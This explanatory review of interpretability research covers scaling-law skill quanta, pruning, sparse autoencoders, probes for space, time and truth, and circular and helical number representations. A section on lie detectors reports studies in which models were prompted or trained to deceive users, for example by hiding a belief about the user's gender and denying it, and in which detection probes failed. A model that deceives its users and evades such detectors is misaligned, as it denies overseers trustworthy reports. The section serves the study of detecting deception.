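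Many of the groups make sense to a reader. One contains the next number in a sequence, where the correct token varies. Another contains line breaks in fixed-width text, a behaviour that Anthropic researchers later studied in Claude. In most groups the model always predicts the same token, though usually for a recognisable reason. The method found a group for the word "time" after "Once upon a" in a model trained on simple stories.

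The group sizes gave a numerical test. An exponent of 0.083 for the loss implies that group size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.083 on a logarithmic plot. The measured slope was −1.24, which Michaud and colleagues consider within their margin of error of at least 0.2. The agreement is weaker than it looks because both slopes contain a fixed −1, and without it the comparison is between 0.24 and 0.083, a factor of almost three. An exponent of 0.24 would mean that doubling a model's size cuts its loss by about 15%. On the parity task, where the true slope is −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

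Another problem is that the clustered tokens are ones the model already predicts confidently. These add little to its average loss, most of which comes from tokens it predicts badly. The clustering also puts each token in a single group, although most tokens are polygenic according to the paper. Clustering 10,000 tokens takes a few hours even for the smallest model. Michaud and colleagues describe the method as "neither very principled nor scalable".

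### Skills that depend on other skills

The parity subtasks are independent, but some skills depend on others, as algebra does on arithmetic. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark added this kind of dependence in *On the creation of narrow AI* (NeurIPS 2025). Their practical question was whether developers could build a system that is strong in one field and knows little else, which might make it cheaper to run, easier to understand and less dangerous.

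In the new task, several control bits can be on at once. Each of the four basic subtasks is to compute the parity of 4 bits out of 64, and a composite subtask is to compute the parity of all 16 of those bits. A network trained only on the composite subtask has a very hard search, because there are nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose 4.

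Of 40 networks trained on the basic subtasks and the composite together, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 trained on the composite alone did. The likely explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. This can't be the full explanation, because 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite, though more slowly. Michaud and his co-authors call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a library of text.

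Even if broad training is sometimes necessary, a developer could train a general network and then remove the unwanted skills. Whether that works depends on where in the network the skills are. The three researchers trained networks on two separate families of parity subtasks, then removed neurons to try to keep one family and delete the other. The unwanted skill often partly came back after a little retraining. They separated the two cleanly by first training on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero.

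They then tried pruning on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, with Python code as the skill to keep. Pruning followed by some retraining beat both training a small model from scratch and distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger one's outputs. But removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. The penalty that had worked well on the parity networks was also less efficient here than pruning and retraining alone. Skills seem to be tangled together in the language model, as they were in the toy task.

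A network could spread a discrete skill over thousands of neurons, so this result doesn't refute the idea of discrete skills, but it does make them harder to use. Michaud, Liu and colleagues had hoped in 2023 that understanding a network would mean listing its quanta and then perhaps rewriting them as something like code, but such a list is less helpful if nobody can separate the quanta. In the Llama experiment, the three researchers also did not test how much the pruned models could still do outside Python, which leaves a gap on the safety side.

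### The same mathematics for sparse autoencoders

During his residency at Goodfire, Michaud applied this kind of reasoning to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). As an SAE gets larger, it reproduces activations better, and its loss also falls as a power law. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked whether a larger SAE also finds more features.

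They treat SAE training as a problem of allocating N dictionary entries among the features in the data, where feature i appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α). In the simplest case, every feature is either present or absent, and one entry captures it fully. The best strategy is then to cover the N most common features, and the loss falls as N^−α. This is the quantization model with features in place of skills.

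A feature manifold, such as a circle, can use many more entries. A handful is enough to reproduce every point on the circle, but with dozens the SAE can give each entry its own short arc. Fewer entries are then active at a time, which training rewards. Suppose the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when the SAE uses n entries for it. If β is greater than α, extra entries soon help little, and the SAE keeps finding new features in proportion to its size, N. If β is smaller than α, entries accumulate on the common manifolds, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

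With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE ten times as large finds only five times as many features. The shortfall can be even larger. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a very low β and all the others were discrete, an SAE with 100 million entries found just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. They trained SAEs on artificial manifolds to get some idea of β. Hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05 and had room for at least 10,000 entries. When the points varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off after about two entries per dimension. Real features, including the circles that Engels, Michaud and others had found in language models, vary in strength like this, so the worst case may be rare.

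The evidence on α is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured how often entries are active in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. Frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. In their notation, however, the slope is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which their model does not allow. The estimate therefore seems to be a slip. They also warn that entries may not match features one to one.

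A more direct check is to look for entries that point in almost the same direction, as they would if they were crowded onto one manifold. The Gemma Scope SAEs contained few of these near-duplicates. In the one SAE that the researchers examined closely, the near-duplicates were never active, so they weren't representing different parts of a manifold. SAEs trained on an image classifier had more near-duplicates, but those could simply be copies of each other.

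The study is unusually clear evidence of influence because it cites the 2023 paper, has the same first author and reuses its central argument. It shows that Michaud took the group's way of thinking to Goodfire, but not whether the company's researchers kept using it after he left.

### Are the skills really discrete?

Michaud spent a year and a half writing an essay on the hypothesis, published in 2026, and introduced it as reflections on his favourite paper. He and his co-authors had from the start called discreteness probably their riskiest assumption, and conceded that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to suppose that most tokens depend on many hidden steps.

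Yizhou Liu, who is also at MIT, proposes a rival theory in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that starts from superposition and does not use skills. Features that share dimensions interfere, and a wider network has more room to keep them apart, so one part of the loss halves when the width doubles. Liu argues that extra layers help mainly by averaging out errors. On this account, a model can improve gradually at everything, and a sudden new ability would need another explanation.

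The two pictures may also be limiting cases of a single theory. The Goodfire study takes its mathematics from Ari Brill's *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* (2024), which uses percolation theory, the physics of how scattered sites join into clusters. Depending on how the data connects, a dataset either forms one dominant smooth surface or breaks into separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. A network improves by approximating the surface more finely in the first case and by learning the clusters one after another in the second, much as in the quantization model. Whether learning is discrete would then depend on the dataset.

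An average loss curve can't distinguish between these theories, because they all predict power laws. Repeating the training runs at each model size would help more. The skill behind a token is probably discrete if the token's loss always drops in one jump, even if the jump comes at a slightly different size each time, and probably not discrete if the loss declines gradually every time. Michaud, Liu and colleagues suggested a version of this test in 2023 but had only one Pythia run per model size.

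### The case for solvable models

In April 2026, 14 researchers, including Michaud, by then at the Astera Institute, defended this style of research more broadly in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026). They argued for a physics of how networks learn, which they call "learning mechanics", and hope it will make numerical predictions that experiments can prove wrong. They compare solvable networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists could work out exactly and then use as a guide to harder cases.

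Their first example is the deep linear network, in which the output is the input multiplied by one matrix after another. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns in stages, starting with the strongest patterns in the data. Ordinary networks likewise tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. A solvable model can also leave out something important. If a network's parameters hardly move during training, theorists can predict its errors on new data very accurately. But such a network never develops new internal features, so it often needs far more data than a real one.

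The best example of using a small model to make choices about a large one concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The best rate usually changes as a network gets wider, and searching for it on a huge model is expensive. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks and worked out how to rescale the starting parameters and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly constant as width grows. Developers can now tune a small model and reuse the result on a large one. The theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at realistic widths.

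Simon and colleagues are more cautious about scaling laws. They list the quantization model as one of several candidate explanations and say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

Simon and colleagues also respond to sceptics who object that decades of work have produced no theory of deep learning, or that the networks theorists understand are primitive next to a large language model. They accept that a full account of language models is a long way off, but expect partial theories to be useful well before then. As examples, they cite the work on learning rates and the scaling laws themselves. A sceptic could fairly reply that the scaling laws are a poor example, since researchers discovered them by measuring real networks and the explanations came later.

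Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both. The objection is a strong one for the quantization model, because α describes how often each skill is needed in the data. A convincing test would be to estimate α from a body of text and predict the scaling curve before anyone trained a model on that text. Gradient clustering can't do this, because it needs gradients from a trained model.

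## Linear probes for space, time and truth

A probe tests for a property chosen in advance, whereas Michaud and his colleagues did not know which quanta they would find in Pythia. In October 2023, Tegmark released two probing studies of language models, one with Gurnee on places and dates and one with Marks on true and false statements. Gurnee and Marks thank each other in the acknowledgements. Both studies used Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta that was then new and is now several generations old.

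### Probing with a handful of neurons

Gurnee learned how to probe models while working outside Tegmark's group, and Tegmark was not a co-author of his first paper on the subject, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, May 2023). An ordinary probe can draw on thousands of neurons, so it may show that a layer contains some information without showing which neurons hold it. Gurnee and his colleagues limited each probe to at most k neurons, lowering k from 256 to 1, and looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models.

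With k = 1, they found a neuron that was active almost only on French text. Setting it to zero raised the smallest model's loss on French by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. In an early layer, three neurons each responded to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, and only their sum identified the phrase reliably. Elhage and colleagues had shown this kind of overlap, called superposition, in a toy model, and here it appeared in a real language model.

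Gurnee and colleagues also warned that a probe's reliability depends on its dataset. If a dataset contrasts politicians' names with random words, a probe for "politician" may be detecting "person" instead. To explain why some features have a dedicated neuron only in larger models, they cited the quantization model, which Michaud, Liu and Tegmark had released two months earlier. So Gurnee was using the group's ideas before he published with Tegmark.

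### A map from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) set out to extract a literal map of the world from a model trained only on text. They collected six sets of names, three with locations and three with dates. The worldwide set of places included only those whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years, so that a model could be expected to have learned about them. The historical figures were the 350 most famous people to have died in each decade, going back to 1000 BC.

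They ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token, once for every layer. For n names and activations of d numbers each, this gives a table A with n rows and d columns. A second table, Y, holds the true latitudes and longitudes, or the dates. The probe is a table of weights W, which ridge regression finds in one step:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. Without it, the probe could memorise its training data, because d is 8,192 in the largest model. Multiplying a new name's activation by W gives the predicted location.

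They scored the predictions on names they had kept out of training, using R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. These are the scores at 60% of the way through the layers:

| Dataset | Names | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
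| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and levelled off. A small neural network did barely better than a linear probe, which suggests that the model encodes the information linearly. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving its name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy considerably.

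### Coordinates or country labels?

A probe could score this well even if the model had no map. The model might just have a separate feature for each country, which is on only when a place is in that country. A probe could then multiply each feature by its country's latitude and add up the results. It would put every French town in the middle of France, and all the geography would come from the researchers' labels.

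Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection and tested it by leaving out one country at a time. They measured each place's error as the share of places whose predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe's training data excluded the country being tested. The probe tended to put held-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. In New York, the error rose to 0.433, not far from random guessing, when they left out one borough at a time. Gurnee and Tegmark called the result weak evidence for a real map, because a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same pattern.

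Gurnee and Tegmark then looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. This is a useful check because the neurons, unlike the probes, were not fitted to the coordinates. One neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held it at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19…", the predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book. When they switched off one space neuron, the model did worst on phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". However, they listed only the ten most affected passages for each neuron, which doesn't show how much the model relies on it in general. For the time neurons, many of those passages ended in the title of an album or song, where it is less obvious that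 a date would help.

In 2026, Barenholtz made a stronger version of the objection in *World Properties without World Models*. He asked how much of the map was already present in word associations. A static word embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, based on which words tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged these lists over the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. Without a language model, he got an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for his probes on the smallest Llama 2 model.

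The associations are often mundane. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names further west were closer to American universities such as Purdue. When Barenholtz used embeddings of whole Wikipedia articles, which separate places that share a name, R² rose to 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. These embeddings predicted dates about as well as Llama 2, but Llama 2 was still much more accurate on places, with a typical error of about 760 km compared with 2,450 km. The comparison also favours the embeddings somewhat, because Barenholtz specified which place each name referred to and the embeddings came from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

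High scores also require little geographic detail. A predictor given only each place's country gets an R² of 0.96, better than any of the probes. Within countries, the correlation between Llama 2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35, though this was far above the 0.06 for one of the word embeddings. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing the average position. Gurnee and Tegmark's test was easier because it left out countries rather than continents, so a probe tested on France had still been trained on Belgium and Spain.

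One of Barenholtz's results supports Gurnee and Tegmark, though. He removed everything in Llama 2's activations that a linear model could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The within-country correlation for latitude rose to 0.55. The model evidently contains finer geographical information, which the ordinary probe captures poorly because differences between countries dominate its score. Word associations accounted for only part of this information.

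The original paper claimed only that the models have the "basic ingredients" of a world model, and conjectured that they use a fuller one for inference. The accuracy figures alone now look like weak evidence even for the ingredients. The neuron experiments are better evidence because they changed the model's behaviour, which can't be done with word embeddings, but the experiments covered only a few neurons.

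### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether a model has one direction for truth that works across subjects. They used templates to write simple statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and translations of Spanish words. They also negated statements with "not" and joined pairs of statements with "and" or "or". By truth they meant only whether a factual statement is correct, not whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

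To choose which activations to probe, Marks and Tegmark gave the 13-billion-parameter model some labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a run in which the city was Toronto, which makes the statement true. Some of the most influential activations were at the statement's last word and its full stop. They guessed that the model stores information there about whether the whole statement is true, and took the activations for their probes from these positions.

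Their probe needs no iterative training. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements, μ₋, from the average activation of the true ones, μ₊:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

For a new activation x, with the overall average already subtracted, the estimated probability that the statement is true is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

so any statement with a positive θ·x counts as true. Marks and Tegmark called this mass-mean probing, and others call it a difference-of-means probe.

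A made-up example in two dimensions shows why they preferred it to logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. Suppose the model marks a true statement by moving its activation two units to the right, and also marks the topic by moving it along a diagonal:

| Statement | Activation x | θ·x | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, about an animal | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
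| False, about a city | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, about an animal | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so θ is (2, 0), exactly the shift that marks truth. Used as a classifier, θ puts two of the four statements on the wrong side of zero, because the topic also affects the score. Logistic regression would find the direction (1, −1), whose score is in the last column, and classify all four correctly. But that direction is 45 degrees away from the one the model uses. Adding θ to the false city statement gives (3, 2), the activation of the true one, while adding (1, −1) gives (2, 1), which matches no activation in the table.

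Marks and Tegmark fixed the classification problem by replacing θ·x with θ·Σ⁻¹x, where Σ describes how the activations vary among statements with the same truth value. They used this correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements. On other datasets they used θ·x, which classified about as well as logistic regression in the two larger models.

In those two models, probes trained only on number comparisons, in both "larger" and "smaller" forms, correctly labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations. Probes generally transferred better in larger models.

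Text likelihood can't explain all of the probes' transfer, although true statements are often more predictable than false ones. Among the Spanish translations, the correlation between truth and the probability the largest model gave the text was 0.95. For statements containing "not", it was −0.89, because a model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained another probe on likely and unlikely nonfactual text. It separated true from false statements on some datasets but did worse than chance on others, especially where the likelier statements tended to be false.

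### Turning false into true

To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the model's activations on false Spanish translations and subtracted it on true ones. They then measured how far the model's answer moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE". A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labelled a false statement true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

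| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
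| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The choice of method mattered greatly in the 13-billion-parameter model, even though the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. This is some of the clearest evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses the probe's direction. In the larger model, the difference between the methods mostly disappeared.

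The last row complicates the result, because a direction that has nothing to do with facts had much of the same effect. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but suggested that it might come from the strong correlation between truth and likelihood in the Spanish translations. If so, those translations were a poor test. Repeating the intervention on the negated translations, where the correlation reverses, would have done much more to separate the effect of truth from that of likelihood.

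### Negation and new domains

Three months before the truth study, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann published *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), which criticized earlier truth probes. They rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probes on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes labelled about 82% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to 60% at best. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training set.

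Marks and Tegmark included negations partly because of this work, and they found the same problem. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite for plain and negated statements. The two directions were at right angles further on and lined up only in later layers. One explanation is that the early layers represent how closely two words are associated, and Paris is associated with France whether or not the sentence contains "not".

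Later studies mostly support this explanation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that failures on negation had more to do with the model than with the probe, and tested models of increasing ability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using the city statements from the 2023 paper. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain statements classified plain statements almost perfectly but got nearly every negated one backwards. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both well. Researchers can therefore often avoid the negation failure by probing deeper in the network.

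Probes have more persistent trouble with difficult statements. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on two-city statements scored 0.57 on these, where 0.5 is chance, and a probe trained on the five-city statements scored only 0.82. Arithmetic with two or three operations caused similar trouble. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain some of the drop. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a plain factual statement also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one.

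Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) went further in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* and rejected the idea of a universal truth direction. Their probes transferred between trivia datasets but generally not to other tasks. However, these probes predicted whether the model's own answers were right, not whether statements it read were true.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two sides in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. They failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with a user. But a single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. The model seems to have some directions that work broadly and others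 that work for only one kind of truth, and a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of both.

Ying and colleagues also showed why a right angle between two probes can be misleading. The activations they studied had 8,192 dimensions but varied along fewer than 100, so two probes can differ in thousands of dimensions that hardly affect any prediction. When the researchers accounted for this, the similarity between two probes' directions predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's data.

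Their steering experiments give less support to the 2023 interpretation. Pushing activations along the narrow directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the broad one made it slightly worse. A general truth direction may exist even if the model doesn't use it to generate text.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, used a one-layer toy model to propose an explanation for why a text predictor would represent truth. In their training data, true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so telling them apart helped the network predict what came next. The network memorised individual facts first and separated true from false much later, which resembles the delayed learning in the MIT group's work on grokking.

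### From truth probes to lie detectors

A model can make a false statement because it is mistaken, because a user asked for fiction, or because it is lying. Of these, only lying is deception, and a model can also deceive without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. There is no obvious reason why a probe for falsehood would respond to such statements.

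Among the positive results on deception, *Rift* (2026) reports a linear probe that was trained on Qwen models and detected deception in two other model families. Different models' activations can't be compared directly, so the probe used each activation's similarity to those of 48 shared reference texts. It also transferred between prompts and languages.

Prompted lies may be easier to detect, because the instruction to lie is in the text. Developers worry more about a model that picked up a hidden aim in training. Marks turned to this problem after the truth study and co-wrote Liars' Bench (2025), a collection of lies that models were prompted or trained to tell. Existing detectors often did little better than chance on it.

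Those results were hard to interpret, because a model trained to say false things may have come to believe them. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to rule this out in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked that the belief affected other tasks. One model denied knowing the user's gender but chose the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French.

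All four of their detectors worked better on prompted lies from more capable models, across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. Three of the four did much worse on the trained lies. A standard deception probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52 in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared (0.5 is chance). A new probe, applied just after the model was asked whether it had lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that showed up there.

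Despite scoring 0.52, the standard probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, so part of the failure came from the cut-off, which was set on ordinary chat text. The probe also did poorly when a prompt gave the model the same secret, so training was not the only cause. Cooney and colleagues found a calibration error in the earlier study behind this probe. That study had reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but the corrected figure was 73%. They concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still help as one tool among several in an audit.

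## Curved representations, from days of the week to line breaks in Claude

Researchers use the probes in the previous section to look for a straight line in activation space along which latitude, or truth, increases. A straight line doesn't suit the days of the week, because they form a cycle in which Monday follows Sunday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that language models represent some properties in two or more dimensions that can't be separated into simpler features. Gurnee, a co-author, was later first author of an Anthropic study of similar curved representations in Claude.

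Researchers usually describe a model's representations as sums of features with one direction each, a view called the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues also treated representations as sums of features, but allowed each feature to span a few dimensions.

### When a feature needs two dimensions

Any two unrelated features can be plotted together on a plane, so the group needed a test for when the second dimension really belongs to the same feature. Take a feature f with several coordinates, rotate it with a matrix R, shift it by a constant c, and split the resulting coordinates into two groups, a and b:

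Rf + c = (a, b)

The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c makes the two groups statistically independent, so that

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

A feature is also reducible if some rotation and shift makes it a mixture, in which b is zero for a fixed share of inputs and those inputs don't overlap with the rest. Latitude and longitude might be independent, which would make them two features. Dog breeds might be a mixture, with a direction for poodles that is active only when the directions for other breeds are not. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way.

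A circle passes the independence test because a point at its far right must be at middle height, and the same is true however one turns the axes. The mixture test is strict enough that even seven points exactly at the corners of a heptagon would fail it, because a line through any two corners contains two sevenths of the days.

Real activations are too noisy for the exact definitions, so Engels and colleagues used two approximate measures. The first is the mutual information between a and b (how much knowing one tells you about the other), taken at the rotation that minimizes it. The second is the largest share of points that fall within a narrow band around any one line. A good candidate for an irreducible feature scores high on the first and low on the second.

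### Circles for days and months

The group used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidates without choosing a property in advance. An SAE is likely to give each short arc of a circle its own dictionary entry, so neighbouring entries will point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore clustered entries with similar directions. For each cluster, they switched off all other entries and plotted what remained of the activations.

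In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each appeared in order around a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The full shape is closer to a cone, because the feature's strength varies along another direction. The researchers first spotted the three GPT-2 circles by eye. The softer measures then ranked days 9th, years 15th and months 28th out of 1,000 groups, although combining the measures differently put months 105th. The researchers found few other groups they could interpret and could not explain why.

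They next tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have them without being able to do the arithmetic.

For the intervention, the researchers fitted a probe for position on the circle and used it to move an activation from one day's point to another's. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, which removed any other record of the day. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. They also tried points across the whole disc and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

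The plane from the SAE entries worked more consistently across layers than the plane from the probe. Both came from Mistral's layer 8, where the probe's plane worked slightly better. At layer 6, the probe's plane had almost no effect, while the SAE's plane worked as well as it had at layer 8. Mistral's representation of "very early on Monday" also lay a little towards Sunday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time and not just seven labels.

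### Adding numbers on a helix

Numbers don't form a cycle, but their last digits repeat. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three open models add two numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 and measured how strongly they repeat at each interval. The pattern repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, there is also a direction along which the activations increase steadily. They combined the two patterns in one formula:

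helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a fitted matrix that turns the nine values in brackets into a full activation. They included 100 partly because the signal at that period was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. With a single period, the formula would describe an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle as it climbs. The four periods give it four circles that share one linear term.

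To add two numbers, a model can turn each dial by the first number and then by the second. This is the Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and others described in 2023 in a small transformer trained on modular addition. For 27 + 58, the dials turn as follows:

| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 58 | Total, less full turns | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | It is odd |
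| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 208.8° | 306° | Its last two digits are 85 |

All four dials would look the same for 185 as for 85, so the model needs the ruler to tell them apart. The smaller dials would be unnecessary if the 100 dial were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the 10 dial, so a little noise could turn 85 into 84. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise suspect that models use dials because adding along a noisy straight line would cause more mistakes.

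GPT-J first represents each of the two numbers as a helix at that number's token. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, bring both helices to the final token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token's vector separately, build the helix for the sum in layers 14 to 18. Later MLPs turn that helix into the answer.

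To measure how much the formula captures, the researchers ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and inserted either the right number's real activation or a simplified version. They recorded how far each raised the model's score for the right answer. They also tried an all-purpose simplification that keeps only the activations' nine main directions of variation, or principal components. These are the best results at any layer:

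| Task | Real activation | Nine components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix recovers 86% of the effect for addition but only about two thirds for multiplying by 1.5 and for the equation. Models probably represent numbers in other ways too. The experiments used only problems that the model gets right, so they provide little evidence about its mistakes.

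The account is less complete for individual neurons. GPT-J can complete 80% of the problems with about 1% of its neurons, and replacing those neurons' inputs with helix formulas keeps roughly three quarters of that performance. Adding two angles requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model does this multiplication. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models.

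Later work at Goodfire supports the base-10 periods but explains month arithmetic differently. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than on the 12-month circle. Asked for six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this using circular representations with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the same 28 neurons in one layer contribute across different tasks.

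Engels and colleagues had called the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in their tasks. Their interventions changed the starting day or month, so they show that models read it from the circle, but they don't show that models use the circle to do the addition. Mistral may still use it that way, since Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama.

### How an attribution graph works

Researchers can test for a circle or a helix once they suspect one, but in a less familiar task they may not know which quantities the model computes. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen, Gurnee and others introduced in 2025, are a way to find out. Researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of features that are rarely active and often interpretable. They then run one prompt and calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the predicted token.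 Removing the weak links leaves a diagram of how the model probably reached that prediction.

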